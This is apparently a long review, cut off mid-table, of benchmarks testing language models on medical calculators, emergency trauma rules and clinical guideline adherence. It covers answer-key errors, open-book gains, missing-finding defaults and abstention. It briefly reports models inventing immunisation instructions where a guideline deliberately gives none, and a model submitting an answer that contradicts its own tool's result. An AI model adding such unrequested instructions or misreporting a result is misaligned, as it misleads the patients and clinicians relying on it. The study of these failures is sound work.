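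Point scores and dates must match the answer key exactly, while results from other equations count as correct if they are within 5% of the key. These margins are not based on clinical thresholds. For example, a HEART score of 4 is marked wrong if the key has 5, although both mean moderate risk. If the key has a creatinine clearance (an estimate of kidney function) of 30.3, an answer of 29 is marked correct, although a common cut-off for kidney function, 30, lies between them.

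GPT-4, the best model in 2024, got 20.8% right when it had to answer at once and 37.9% when it reasoned step by step. With one worked example for the same calculator, it got 50.9% right, or about 60% for the equations and 36% for the point scores, which are closer to decision rules.

Khandekar and colleagues also had GPT-4 sort the wrong answers by cause. They checked a sample of 200 by hand and found that GPT-4 had sorted 89% correctly. The next table shows GPT-4's own errors as a share of all questions.

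| First error in the answer | No example | One worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong formula or scoring rule | 35% | 20% |
| Wrong value taken from the note | 19% | 13% |
| Wrong arithmetic | 8% | 16% |

The example helped most with recall, since it shows the formula or the points in use. It is unlikely to have made GPT-4 worse at arithmetic. The table counts only the first error in each answer, so it leaves out arithmetic errors in answers that start from the wrong formula. With the example, more answers started from the right formula, so the table counted more of the arithmetic errors that followed. In one of these, GPT-4 wrote the correct calculation for LDL cholesterol, 215 − 10 − (385 / 5), but gave the result as 142 instead of 128.

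### Errors in the answer key

Some of the wrong answers were not wrong. Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, compared all 55 reference programs with their clinical sources and found over 20 errors. Two of them show how a small slip in the code can spoil a whole group of answers:

- The Charlson index adds points for chronic diseases. A programmer had typed "liver_diease", so the program gave no liver points to any patient with liver disease.
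- APACHE II measures how ill an intensive-care patient is. The program and the data used different names for severe organ failure or a weakened immune system, so the points for chronic ill health never entered the total.

For patients with these conditions, a model is marked wrong if it applies the published score correctly and right if it omits the same points.

Ye and colleagues estimate that at least 27% of the answers in the original test set are probably wrong or impossible to calculate from the note. They recomputed the answer key using a newer model, and three physicians worked out 50 of the answers themselves. The physicians agreed with the original key in 20% of cases and with the recomputed key in 74%. The 50 cases came from those where the two keys differed most, so the 20% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. Still, scoring against the original key understated the accuracy of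 leading models by 16 to 23 percentage points.

The benchmark's makers have since released a corrected version, MedCalc-Bench Verified, with 1,100 test questions. It still counts a finding that the note doesn't mention as absent or normal. Vera Zúñiga checked 584 of the real notes, for five calculators, and found that the documented facts were enough to determine the patient's category in only 52% of them. For the HEART score, the figure was 13%. A model gets no credit for replying that it can't give a HEART score without a troponin result, though that reply may be medically right.

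### Giving the model the formula

Doctors look up APACHE II rather than memorise it, and Krohn-Grimberghe argues that a test should allow a model to do the same. The audit therefore included an open-book test on MedCalc-Bench Verified, in which the prompt contained the calculator's formula or points table, the inputs it needs and their units. Another prompt added guidance on the order of the steps and on which hospital visit to take the values from. The models were GLM-4.6V and GLM-4.7, two mid-range systems from the Chinese company Zhipu AI.

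| Model | Questions | No specification | Specification | Specification and guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6V | 1,100 | 51.9% | 81.5% | 82.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 275 | 36.0% | 85.5% | 84.0% |

With the specification, GLM-4.6V answered 325 more questions correctly without extra training. The guidance added almost nothing, which suggests that the formula accounted for the improvement.

It is less certain how much of the gain is due to recall. Both models had access to Python but no instructions on whether to use it. Krohn-Grimberghe suspects that GLM-4.6V ran code on some baseline questions, which would explain why it beat its successor at baseline. The 51.9% may therefore include answers calculated with code. The open-book prompt printed in the audit also includes an instruction to list every value with its unit before answering, which the baseline prompt lacks. That instruction alone could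 prevent some mistakes.

The specifications also have a drawback, because they came from the same reference programs that produced the benchmark's answer key. They give the model the formula, but also show which version the benchmark uses and how it handles special cases. Some of the 29.6-point gain probably comes from matching the benchmark's conventions, which would not help a patient.

To estimate the highest achievable score, Krohn-Grimberghe gave GPT-5.2, with search and other tools, the 198 questions that GLM-4.6V still got wrong when given the specification and guidance. GPT-5.2 solved 140. Adding these to GLM's 902 correct answers gives 1,042 of 1,100, or 94.7%. According to the audit, 19 of the other 58 were marked wrong because of the answer key or the grading, and 10 were ambiguous. Counting those 29 as correct gives 97.4%.

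The estimate assumes that GPT-5.2 would also have solved all 902 questions that GLM-4.6V solved, but GPT-5.2 never attempted them. If it had missed 3% of them, the lower figure would be about 92%. The sorting of the last 58 questions also relied partly on GPT-5.2's assessment of its own answers. The range is best read as an estimate of how many questions are answerable at all, and no single model has achieved it in this test.

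### Separating recall, extraction and arithmetic

Krohn-Grimberghe divides the benchmark's difficulty into about 30 points for recalling the formula, 5 to 13 for arithmetic and 3 to 5 for extraction. The first estimate comes from comparing the same model with and without the specification, so it is reasonably direct. The other two rely on comparing GLM with GPT-5.2. A stronger model with more tools probably both reads notes and calculates better, so the gap between the two models is probably not all due to arithmetic.

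Individual errors are easier to assign. Without tools, GLM-4.7 worked out 0.9938⁵³ as 0.7246 when the correct value is 0.7192, which is an arithmetic error. In another case, a man of 51 had a creatinine of 1.0 at an outpatient visit and 2.0 when he came to the emergency department six days later. GLM-4.7 used the first value. His creatinine clearance is

(140 − 51) × 49 / (72 × 2.0) = 30.3

and with a creatinine of 1.0 the same formula gives 60.6. A model can apply the formula faultlessly and still report twice the kidney function the patient has.

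An experiment from October 2026 isolates knowledge of the rule more cleanly. In *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes*, Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 write a Python program for each of the 55 calculators, then ran the programs on correct inputs. The model did not have to read values from a note or do the arithmetic, so any mistake had to be in the program. Programs that GPT-5.5 wrote directly answered 74.5% of the questions correctly. When it could use rules retrieved from the web and repair each program against eight solved cases, the programs answered 94.9% correctly.

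So even a much newer model got about a quarter of the questions wrong because of the rule or its conventions. Zhong and colleagues did not test retrieval and repair separately. The eight cases included the expected answers, so GPT-5.5 could have learned the benchmark's conventions from them, as GLM may have done from the specifications.

For the complete task, the team trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to read the notes and pass the values to the programs. This system got 86.7% right. Of its 146 errors, 80 began with a wrongly extracted value and 66 with the program. In one extraction error, the note said that a man with chest pain took atorvastatin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, but the model failed to infer that he had high cholesterol, so his HEART score came out as 4 instead of 5.

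In one program error, the code searched for "cortisone" before "hydrocortisone". It found the shorter word inside the longer one, treated the patient's drug as cortisone, and returned an equivalent dexamethasone dose of 4.89 mg instead of 6.03 mg. Code like this is a rule executor, meaning it always returns the same output for the same input. Its mistakes are therefore easy to find and fix, but until someone fixes this one, the code will return the wrong dose for every patient on hydrocortisone.

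General models have come close to the same score. Zhong and colleagues cite 86.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic tested in February 2026 with Python for the calculations. They don't consider their own half-point lead significant, and they list Sonnet's result separately from the open-book ones. If Sonnet had no specification to read, relying on recall lowered its score far less than it lowered GLM-4.6V's.

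Scores without tools are much lower on average. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models, many of them small, and reports a mean of 43.9% on MedCalc-Bench. With access to Python and a calculator, a few of the models given these tools improved greatly, others barely changed, and several got worse, often because they never used the tools or still got the wrong result with them.

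### What a low closed-book score leaves open

Closed-book errors often come from recalling a rule incorrectly rather than from improvising. When Khandekar and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a Wells score for deep vein thrombosis, it named the right items but gave some of them the wrong points. Such an answer is no safer than an improvised one, but supplying the rule's text may be enough to correct it.

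The open-book results support this. GLM-4.6V failed 48% of the questions without the specification and 18.5% with it. For most of the questions it had failed, it evidently could read the note and apply the formula once it was given the formula. Its low closed-book score therefore understated how well it could apply a rule it was given.

A high open-book score also shows only that a model can apply a rule on request. Every MedCalc-Bench question names the calculator and asks for its result, which tells the model to use the rule. Someone who describes chest pain to a chatbot does neither, and the model may then improvise instead of using the rule.

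### When a score has several versions

The MELD score measures the severity of liver disease and helps determine who receives a transplant first. The original uses three blood results. A later version, MELD-Na, adds sodium, and MELD 3.0 also includes albumin and the patient's sex. The same patient can therefore have a different score under each version. Krohn-Grimberghe lists such conflicts between versions among the three main causes of error in the closed-book test, and also gives the example of the 2009 and 2021 versions of CKD-EPI, an equation for kidney function.

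The audit counts the benchmark's use of MELD-Na as an error and replaces it with MELD 3.0. A model that remembers MELD-Na perfectly can then be marked wrong for an answer that was previously marked right. The model extracted the values and did the calculation correctly, so its mistake, if it is one, is its choice of rule.

Recalling a formula and doing the arithmetic correctly doesn't guarantee a match with the benchmark's answers. Vera Zúñiga wrote code for the Cockcroft-Gault equation, which estimates creatinine clearance, and ran it on the benchmark's own inputs. It reproduced only 51% of the benchmark's answers. The benchmark uses the patient's actual, ideal or adjusted weight depending on body-mass index, and the code didn't include that rule.

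Testers can distinguish an outdated rule from a botched calculation by calculating the answer under every known version of the rule and checking which one, if any, the model's answer matches. Heston and Hwang did this with Claude's wrong Geneva totals, a minority of which matched the simplified version. A grader who only marks answers right or wrong can't tell which error the model made. A doctor would want to know, because an outdated rule at least has studies behind it, unlike a botched one.

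A test can remove the ambiguity by naming the version in the question. But patients and doctors will often just ask for "the MELD score", and the model then has to identify the current version.

### Changing the rule on purpose

When the prompt contains the published rule, the text and the model's memory usually agree, so a correct answer can't show which one the model used. Mao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *MedCalc-Eval and MedCalc-Env*, built a larger collection of 709 calculation tasks and wrote prompts with and without the text of the rule, but all the rules they supply are genuine. None of the calculator studies described here alters a rule to test whether the model follows the changed text or its memory of the published version.

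Such a test would be simple to build. The prompt could contain a revised Geneva score in which a heart rate of 95 or more counts for 2 points instead of 5. A patient with a heart rate of 104 and no other finding would then have 2 points and be at low risk, whereas the published score gives 5 points and intermediate risk. A model that answers "intermediate" has probably recalled the published score instead of applying the one in the prompt.

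Testers would need to test the model on the unaltered score for comparison, because Claude made many errors with that too. The prompt would also have to say that the score has been revised. Otherwise, a model that assumes the 2 is a misprint and uses the published 5 may be showing good judgement.

Krohn-Grimberghe came close to running this test by accident. The specifications came from the original programs, including their faults, but the audit graded answers against corrected programs where possible. Where the supplied text had a fault, the model's answer could have shown whether it followed the text or the published score, but the audit doesn't report those questions separately.

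Warner and colleagues observed a related error in 13 cases, a small part of the test. Gemini 3 Pro Preview called a tool, received the correct value, and then submitted a different answer.

### Choosing the calculator

The questions in MedCalc-Bench name the score to use, so they don't test the first step in following a rule, which is choosing the right one. Wan, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested only that step in *Humans and Large Language Models in Clinical Decision Support*. They searched published case reports for places where the doctors had used one of 35 calculators, cut each report off before that point, and asked which calculator would be useful. Each of the 1,009 questions offered up to four calculators and "none of the above", which was correct a fifth of the time.

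The best of nine models was OpenAI's o1, from December 2024. It scored 66.0% on a subset of 100 questions, while two human annotators, a medical student and a first-year resident, averaged 79.5%. One of them scored 90% and the other 69%, so the higher scorer was clearly better than o1 and the other was about level with it. On the full set o1 scored 75.4%, so the subset may have been harder than the rest.

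Some of o1's errors are open to dispute, because the correct answer was the calculator used in the case report, and another might have served as well. In one case o1 rejected a cardiovascular risk calculator, saying it was only for patients without existing disease. Wan and colleagues think o1 may have been referring to a different version, since several are online.

These results are now mostly of historical interest. Two newer benchmarks, *MedMCP-Calc* and *MedCalc-Pro*, make choosing the calculator part of the task. *MedMCP-Calc* (2026) grades models including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro on this choice separately from evidence gathering and numerical precision. *MedCalc-Pro* (2026) has 2,268 cases, some of which state only what the doctor wants to know, without naming a calculator. Others need several calculators, or one that uses another's result as input. Choosing the calculator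 no longer seems to be the weak point, at least for the Geneva score, since Claude usually named that score unprompted when it explained its answer.

That case had few plausible alternatives. Wan and colleagues also made the choice easier by never offering two calculators with a similar purpose, such as the two common pneumonia severity scores, in the same question. Doctors often have to choose between such pairs.

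## Emergency trauma rules: choosing the rule and handling missing findings

Unlike models taking MedCalc-Bench, emergency doctors have to choose which rule to use. Several rules may cover an injured patient, or none may, and a hurried note often omits a finding that the rule needs. *CDR-Agent* (Xiang, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built for this setting, in which a language model reads the note and a rule executor applies the rule.

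### The NEXUS criteria and their rivals

Doctors fear missing a broken neck, so they used to X-ray nearly everyone with blunt trauma, meaning an injury from a blow, fall or crash. *Validity of a set of clinical criteria to rule out injury* (2000) tested a way to avoid some of those X-rays at 21 US centres. Under its NEXUS criteria, named after the National Emergency X-Radiography Utilization Study, a doctor can skip neck imaging only if all five of these hold:

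- the midline at the back of the neck is not tender;
- the patient shows no sign of intoxication;
- the patient is normally alert;
- the patient has no focal neurological deficit, such as weakness in one arm;
- the patient has no painful injury elsewhere that could mask neck pain.

The criteria caught 810 of 818 neck injuries in that study, according to *Cervical spine clearance in pediatric trauma patients*.

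They do less well in children. Lee, Ahmad and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Cervical Spine Injury Clinical Prediction Rules for Children*, applied three neck rules to the same 22,430 injured children, 433 of whom had a neck injury. One was the Canadian C-spine rule, and another came from PECARN, a US research network of children's emergency departments.

| Rule | Neck injuries missed | Children sent for imaging |
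|---|---|---|
| PECARN | 29 | 41.1% |
| Canadian C-spine | 40 | 43.8% |
| NEXUS | 62 | 35.7% |

The comparison favours PECARN somewhat, because its developers derived it from these same children, and Lee and colleagues had to approximate some items of the other two rules. Still, seven of the children NEXUS would have missed needed surgery.

Checking eligibility would not have prevented this. *Prospective observational study to assess the performance accuracy of clinical decision rules* lists the Canadian rule as covering people aged 16 and over, and PECARN those under 18. NEXUS has no age limit, although only 3,065 of its 34,069 patients were children. A system that checks only the stated limits could therefore apply NEXUS to a ten-year-old.

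The Canadian rule requires imaging for everyone aged 65 or over, while NEXUS can clear some of these patients without it. Tran, Jeanmonod and colleagues (2016), in *Prospective Validation of Modified NEXUS Cervical Spine Injury Criteria*, note that this difference and several case reports cast doubt on using NEXUS in older patients, even though its validation included 2,943 of them.

### One note, step by step

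Xiang and colleagues wrote 15 trauma rules by hand as Python functions and gave each a description in words. Suppose the system receives this invented note:

*Man, 34. Car hit from behind at traffic lights. Sore neck since. Fully alert, has not been drinking. Normal strength and feeling in all limbs. No other injuries.*

The doctor did not record whether the midline of his neck was tender.

1. **Selection.** An embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, measures how similar the note is to each of the 15 descriptions. Similarity scores run higher for some notes than for others, so no fixed cut-off would work. The system instead fits a bell curve to the 15 scores and picks any rule that stands out at the 5% level. If this is a one-sided test, the cut-off is the mean plus 1.645 standard deviations. Say NEXUS scores 0.86 and the other 14 rules average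 0.76, with a standard deviation of 0.02. All 15 scores together then have a mean of 0.767 and a standard deviation of 0.032, which puts the cut-off at 0.82. Only NEXUS passes.
2. **Extraction.** GPT-4o receives the definitions of the five NEXUS variables and returns those it can determine from the note. It returns "False" for intoxication, altered alertness, neurological deficit and distracting injury, and leaves out tenderness.
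3. **Eligibility.** Exclusion criteria remove any selected rule that does not cover the patient, such as a PECARN rule for an adult. NEXUS stays.
4. **Execution.** The NEXUS function looks up all five variables and uses "False" for any that is missing. All five are now "False", so it returns "Imaging not necessary".

Every step worked as designed, but the note does not justify the result. If the doctor had pressed on the man's neck and found it tender, the same function would have recommended imaging.

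### How well the system chose rules

Xiang and colleagues tested CDR-Agent on two sets of notes. For the synthetic set, they took 400 children from PECARN's studies, half with head injuries and half with abdominal injuries, and used GPT-4o to help turn each child's recorded findings into a short note. No findings are missing from these notes, and the only correct choice for each is the PECARN rule for that child's injury.

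The other set, CDR-Bench, has 144 notes drawn from hospital records, medical exam questions and a public collection called Augmented Clinical Notes. Emergency physicians decided which of the 15 rules applied to each note. No rules applied to 36.8% of the notes, and the rest had an average of 2.83 applicable rules.

For comparison, a plain GPT-4o received each note with all 15 rules and had to give the results itself. In the table, an exact match means the system chose all the labelled rules and no others. The F1 score gives partial credit and penalizes both missed and extra rules.

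| Notes | System | Exact match | F1 | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Plain GPT-4o | 0.420 | 0.735 | 0.818 | 0.708 |
| | CDR-Agent | 0.983 | 0.994 | 0.983 | 0.687 |
| CDR-Bench | Plain GPT-4o | 0.426 | 0.608 | 0.936 | 0.652 |
| | CDR-Agent | 0.513 | 0.592 | 0.683 | 0.983 |

The synthetic notes made selection easy for CDR-Agent, which mostly had to distinguish head injuries from abdominal ones. The plain model's F1 was much higher than its exact-match score, so it probably often chose the right rule but added others. Some of those additions may have been sensible. For example, a child who hits their head in a car crash may also need a neck rule, but the label contains only the rule from the study that enrolled the child.

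The agent's lead is much less impressive on CDR-Bench. It scored 0.513 against the plain model's 0.426, a difference of about a dozen notes that could be due to chance, and the plain model had a slightly better F1. A program that always answered "no rule applies" would match about 37% of the notes. The grading was also lenient, since an answer counted as correct if it matched any one of the physicians' sets of labels.

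The bell curve may be part of the problem. If no rule fits a note and its 15 scores behave like independent draws from one bell curve, each score has about a 5% chance of passing the cut-off. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54%, so the system would pick an irrelevant rule for roughly half of these notes. The synthetic set has no such notes. Separate results for the CDR-Bench notes that fit no rule would show whether this happened, but Xiang and colleagues do not report them.

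GPT-4o dates from May 2024 and is several generations old, but later models have also had trouble when the question does not name the rule. *MedMCP-Calc* gave 23 models 118 clinical tasks that each require several calculators. Claude Opus 4.5 did best and chose 66.7% of the required calculators, compared with 59.8% for GPT-5. In *MedCalc-Pro*, the best system's F1 was 99.6% when the question named the calculator and 60.0% when the question gave only a clinical goal and the patient needed several calculators.

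These scores probably understate what the models can do, because a model loses credit in both benchmarks for choosing a reasonable alternative to a "required" calculator. In *MedMCP-Calc*, GPT-5 drafted the workflows that determine the correct calculators, though people then reviewed them. In *MedCalc-Pro*, most of the cases with several calculators come from grouping MedCalc-Bench questions about the same patient, so the correct set includes only the calculators those questions happened to cover. Still, the results suggest that Claude's success in naming the Geneva score is weak evidence that it would do well on harder choices.

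### What the sensitivity figures measure

Sensitivity and specificity require a correct answer for every patient, and the two datasets define it differently. PECARN recorded whether each child had a brain or abdominal injury, so sensitivity on the synthetic notes is the share of injured children for whom the system recommended imaging. The CDR-Bench notes lacked such diagnoses, so Xiang and colleagues had GPT-4o infer whether each patient had received the imaging in question and used that as the label.

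A system that follows a rule perfectly can still score poorly against the CDR-Bench labels, because doctors scan many patients whom the rule would clear, and each of these counts as a miss. The plain model may also have had an advantage, because it read the same notes from which GPT-4o had inferred the labels. Any hint in the notes that a scan took place could have made both models more likely to answer "imaging".

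The synthetic label is closer to what matters for patients, but it doesn't measure rule adherence either, because the rules produce many false positives. *Pediatric head trauma algorithm for head CT decision-making in the emergency department* gives the PECARN head rule for children aged two and over. A child is at low risk if they have normal mental status and no loss of consciousness, serious injury mechanism, vomiting, severe headache or signs of a fracture at the base of the skull.

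UC Davis Health (2024) describes a validation of the PECARN head and abdominal rules at six trauma centres, with 19,999 children in the head-injury group. According to NICHD, the US child health institute, 14,352 of these children were two or older, and the rule detected 168 of their 170 significant brain injuries. It classified 6,017 as low risk, of whom 6,015 had no such injury, so its specificity was 6,015 / (14,352 − 170), or 42%. CDR-Agent's specificity of 0.687 was measured on a different mix of patients and does not show that it applied the rules wrongly.

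Xiang and colleagues could have tested adherence directly, because they had the original table of findings for every synthetic patient. They could have run the PECARN code on that table and compared the results with the agent's output for each child.

### When "not examined" becomes "no imaging"

The NEXUS function replaces every missing finding with "False", so it returns "Imaging not necessary" for an empty record, even if nobody has examined the patient. The original criteria require the doctor to establish that all five warning signs are absent before deciding against imaging.

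One positive finding is enough for NEXUS to recommend imaging, so replacing an unknown finding with "False" can change the advice only toward less imaging. This default would tend to produce the low sensitivity and very high specificity that CDR-Agent showed on CDR-Bench.

Xiang and colleagues call the agent's behaviour conservative and attribute it mainly to notes with too little information. Here "conservative" means reluctant to order scans, which can leave a broken neck undetected. The notes were also not the only cause. Replacing GPT-4o with the older GPT-4 raised sensitivity from 0.683 to 0.786 on the same notes with the same defaults, so GPT-4o had probably overlooked findings that were there.

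They chose this default because it stops the model from inventing findings that would trigger needless scans, and because an automated test has no clinician to ask. They write that clinicians could supply the missing values in practice. But the function returns the same output whether the doctor found no tenderness or never checked for it, so a clinician who sees only the result has no reason to supply the missing values.

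Such gaps are common in real records. *Factors Associated with Overutilization of Computed Tomography of the Cervical Spine* describes a review of emergency charts in which the reviewers planned to apply both the Canadian rule and NEXUS. They had to drop the Canadian rule because doctors had not documented enough of its items.

### Asking, abstaining or assuming the worst

A missing finding matters only if it could change the result. *ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) expresses this by comparing the threshold, T, with the lowest and highest totals that the known findings allow, S_min and S_max. The result is settled if S_min ≥ T or S_max < T, and open if S_min < T ≤ S_max.

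For NEXUS, the total is the number of warning signs and T is 1. The driver with the sore neck has no known warning signs and one unknown, so S_min = 0, S_max = 1 and the result is open. If he had been drunk, S_min would be 1 and he would need imaging whether or not his neck was tender.

When the patient is still there, the obvious remedy is to ask about missing findings. Vera Zúñiga compared several policies on 1,200 synthetic cases, using a simulated clinician to answer questions. Half the cases were designed so that the note did not settle the risk category. Asking about every missing input took 1.78 questions per case, while asking only about inputs that could change the risk category took 0.92. Both policies chose the right category in 99.4% of cases and put 0.1% of patients in too low a category. Treating missing findings as normal gave the right category in 91.2% of cases and too low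 a category in 8.5%.

Abstaining makes sense when nobody can answer, but models often fail to abstain. Watanabe and colleagues tested eight models on scoring systems that each model could explain correctly. The models were almost always right when they had complete information. When missing information left the result open and the models had to give only a final judgement, GPT-5.2 correctly replied "unable to determine" in 11% of cases, Gemini 3 Pro in 43% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 57%.

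Step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-5.2's score to 57%. Even then, 102 of the 125 errors across all eight models came from filling in a plausible value, typically by treating an unmentioned finding as absent, the same assumption that was programmed into the NEXUS function. A stern warning against mistakes raised Claude's score on the open cases from 60% to 77% but lowered its score on the settled cases from 100% to 93%.

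Being able to ask questions seems to help a lot. Claude Opus 5.5 could question Vera Zúñiga's simulated clinician, and it answered too early in only 0.2% of cases. This rose to 2.7% when the clinician sometimes gave wrong answers, vague answers or no answer.

**Assuming the worst** means treating the driver's neck as tender and sending him for imaging. This guards against missing a fracture, but he may get a scan he doesn't need. As a general policy it could defeat the purpose of NEXUS, since any note that recorded four of the five items as absent and omitted the fifth would lead to imaging. Vera Zúñiga used the highest remaining risk category as a fallback for cases that stayed open. With this fallback and the unreliable clinician, the policies limited to useful questions placed 9.6% to 12.9% of patients in a category that was too high and at most 0.5% in one that was too low.

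The way a test scores abstention can hide this difference. Vera Zúñiga counted every abstention as an error, so with the unreliable clinician, treating missing findings as normal scored slightly higher (88.0% correct) than asking only useful questions (87.0%). But treating missing findings as normal put 8.4% of patients in too low a category, compared with 0.3% for the policy that asked.

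## Guideline benchmarks: knowing a recommendation, applying it, and following its steps

A trauma rule such as NEXUS fits on a card and gives one answer for each set of findings. Clinical practice guidelines are longer and less definite. One guideline may contain many recommendations, some of which apply only after the doctor has answered several questions in turn. Researchers testing a language model against a guideline must first decide what counts as following it, and they have chosen quite different measures.

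### Early tests on hospital records

*Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2024) tested models on the records of 2,400 real patients with abdominal pain. Each patient had appendicitis, pancreatitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder) or diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the colon). The model read the patient's history, then requested examinations, blood tests and scans until it was ready to give a diagnosis and treatment plan. The database's terms barred sending records to commercial services such as ChatGPT, so the study used models built on Meta's Llama 2, which are now long out of date.

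These models often skipped steps that the guidelines require. All the guidelines call for a physical examination, but one model requested it for only 64% of patients. The model that was best at ordering blood tests included pancreatic enzymes in only 56.5% of pancreatitis cases. The models' treatment recommendations were also often incomplete. When they correctly diagnosed appendicitis, they recommended removing the appendix about 97% of the time but antibiotics at most 26% of the time.

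Newer models do far better. In *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 correctly diagnosed 91.7% of 546 admissions from the same hospital database. Among patients whom every system diagnosed correctly, it ordered 95.1% of the treatments that the guidelines indicated. On a separate measure of drug orders, 79.7% of its decisions followed the guidelines, compared with 81.4% for the care that the hospital recorded on the first day. Doctors evidently depart from guidelines too, so a model's score is hard to interpret without a comparable score for doctors.

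### One conversation for each recommendation

Hager's team covered four diseases, while *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (Tan, Dai and colleagues, 2026) was meant to cover all of medicine. Its benchmark, CPGBench, draws on 3,418 guidelines published since 2015 by bodies in nine countries and regions and by two international organisations. GPT-4o extracted 32,155 recommendations from these guidelines. For each one, DeepSeek-R1 wrote a conversation in which a doctor gives a patient the recommended advice.

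One recommendation is that everyone aged six months or over should have a flu vaccine each year unless there is a medical reason not to. In a conversation built on it, a parent might ask how to keep a toddler healthy over the winter, and the doctor would suggest the vaccine. CPGBench uses such a conversation for three measures:

- For content detection, the model reads the whole conversation and lists any clinical recommendations in it. It passes if the list includes the flu vaccine.
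- For title grounding, the model also has to name the guideline that the recommendation comes from.
- For adherence, the conversation stops just before the doctor gives the advice, and the model writes the next reply. It passes if that reply recommends the vaccine.

The third measure is of concordance, because a reply passes if it matches the recommendation, however the model arrived at it. GPT-4o matched some recommendations published after its release. Tan and colleagues examined 20 such cases and found that new guidelines often repeat older advice, and that some recommendations require little more than tact.

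GPT-5, from August 2025, had the best overall results of the eight models. The table shows it with three others.

| Model | Detected the recommendation | Named the right source | Gave the recommended advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.5% | 29.7% | 63.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.6% | 13.2% | 50.0% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B (a medical model) | 71.1% | 4.8% | 49.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.4% | 5.3% | 21.8% |

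Across all eight models, detection ranged from 71.1% to 89.6%, correct titles from 3.6% to 29.7%, and recommended advice from 21.8% to 63.2%. Tan and colleagues identified 6,632 recommendations where an error could cause death or severe harm within hours or days. GPT-5 detected more of these (86.9%) but gave the recommended advice slightly less often (61.3%).

### Is it a gap between knowing and doing?

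Tan and colleagues call the difference between the first and last columns a "know-do" gap, meaning that the models know the guidelines but fail to apply them. But the detection scores are weak evidence of knowledge. The doctor has already stated the recommendation in the conversation, so a model can pass by reading carefully, even if it has never seen the guideline. Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, detected as many recommendations as GPT-5 but gave the right advice only a third as often. If detection measured knowledge of guidelines, these equal scores would mean that the two models know about the same amount, which is unlikely.

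The title measure tests memory of guideline names, which is less useful than memory of the recommendations. A doctor can give sound advice about flu vaccines without remembering what the guideline is called. Wrong titles matter mainly when a patient or doctor wants to check the advice, because a false reference leads them to the wrong document or to none.

Comparing closed-book and open-book answers separates recall from application better. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) makes this comparison for 28 models, including several current ones, using 142 questions about Australian health policy. The questions cover topics such as which patients qualify for a subsidised drug or a funded vaccine. Each question has one checkable answer, and a program marks responses by exact match, without using a model as judge.

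Without the rule, accuracy ranged from 51.5% for Llama 4 Maverick to 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra Pro. In 791 cases, a model answered incorrectly without the rule, with it, or both times. In 684 of these cases (86%), the model was wrong without the rule but right with it. In 81 it was wrong both times, and in 26 it was right without the rule but wrong with it. So the main problem on these questions was recall, much as it was with the medical calculators.

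That comparison favors the models because Epstein supplied the exact clause that contained the answer, whereas a doctor or a search tool would have to find it. More than a third of the questions concern billing, and Epstein, a general practitioner, wrote all the answers without independent review. The questions also ask directly for the rule, while in a CPGBench conversation the model must notice that a recommendation applies. GPT-5 may therefore have missed some advice because it didn't notice that the advice applied, and neither benchmark measures this failure separately.

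AusClinBench also includes five immunisation questions where the guideline deliberately gives no instruction. The models gave one anyway in 82% of their answers. Following a guideline includes not adding instructions where it deliberately gives none, and a benchmark made only of positive recommendations cannot test this.

### What the 56 clinicians checked

CPGBench relies on language models at nearly every stage, so Tan and colleagues had people check samples of the work. Fifty-six clinicians licensed in China reviewed 1,500 conversations in Chinese translation. They rated nearly all of them at least partly suitable for the test and gave more than 92% full marks for leading up to the recommendation naturally. But they found only 44.3% free of clinical shortcomings, such as a doctor failing to mention a treatment's risks.

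Clinicians and postgraduate medical students also graded a sample of the tested models' answers, to check whether GPT-4o's grades were reliable. GPT-4o and the human graders had good agreement on whether an answer gave the recommended advice, with a kappa of 0.70. But Tan and colleagues calculated this kappa only from answers that the human graders marked as clearly right or clearly wrong. The human graders marked another 44% as partly right. GPT-4o didn't have that option, so it failed 57% of these answers and passed the rest.

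In one case, a guideline recommended tebentafusp, a drug for melanoma of the eye. GPT-4o told the patient that newer treatments "like immunotherapy" might be an option. The judge, also GPT-4o, passed the reply because tebentafusp is an immunotherapy, though a patient could hardly act on advice that vague. Because so many replies were borderline, a stricter or more lenient judge could substantially lower or raise GPT-5's 63.2%. The ranking of the models is more reliable, since the same judge graded them all.

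### Scoring the path as well as the answer

CPGBench checks for a single piece of advice. Many guidelines also specify the steps for reaching a recommendation, such as asking about pregnancy before choosing an antibiotic. *Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces the MEGA-CDP benchmark to score those steps. The model is given the guideline, so it does not have to recall it.

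GPT-5.2 converted 2,274 English and Chinese guidelines into trees of yes-or-no questions. The trees contain 42,353 clinical decision pathways, each a route from the top of a tree to a final decision. GPT-5.2 then wrote a patient case to fit each pathway. The main test uses 7,458 cases from 440 guidelines and has two versions. In the single-turn version, the model being tested receives the guideline and the full case, and writes out its steps and its decision. In the multi-turn version, it receives the guideline but has to ask for the patient's details one question at a time, and its questions count as its steps.

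A judge model, GPT-5.4 Mini, compares every step the tested model took with every step of the reference pathway and rates how well each pair matches. Chen and colleagues turn each rating into a distance between 0 (the same decision point, handled the same way) and 1 (no match), then calculate a pathway consistency cost.

The ankle rule can serve as a small example. Suppose the reference pathway asks whether there is pain near the malleoli, whether the bone is tender, and whether the patient can take four steps. A model notes the pain, notes that the patient can walk, and decides against an X-ray. It never considers bone tenderness. The distances might look like this:

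| Reference step | Model's step 1: pain near the malleolus | Model's step 2: patient can walk |
|---|---|---|
| Pain near the malleoli | 0.1 | 0.9 |
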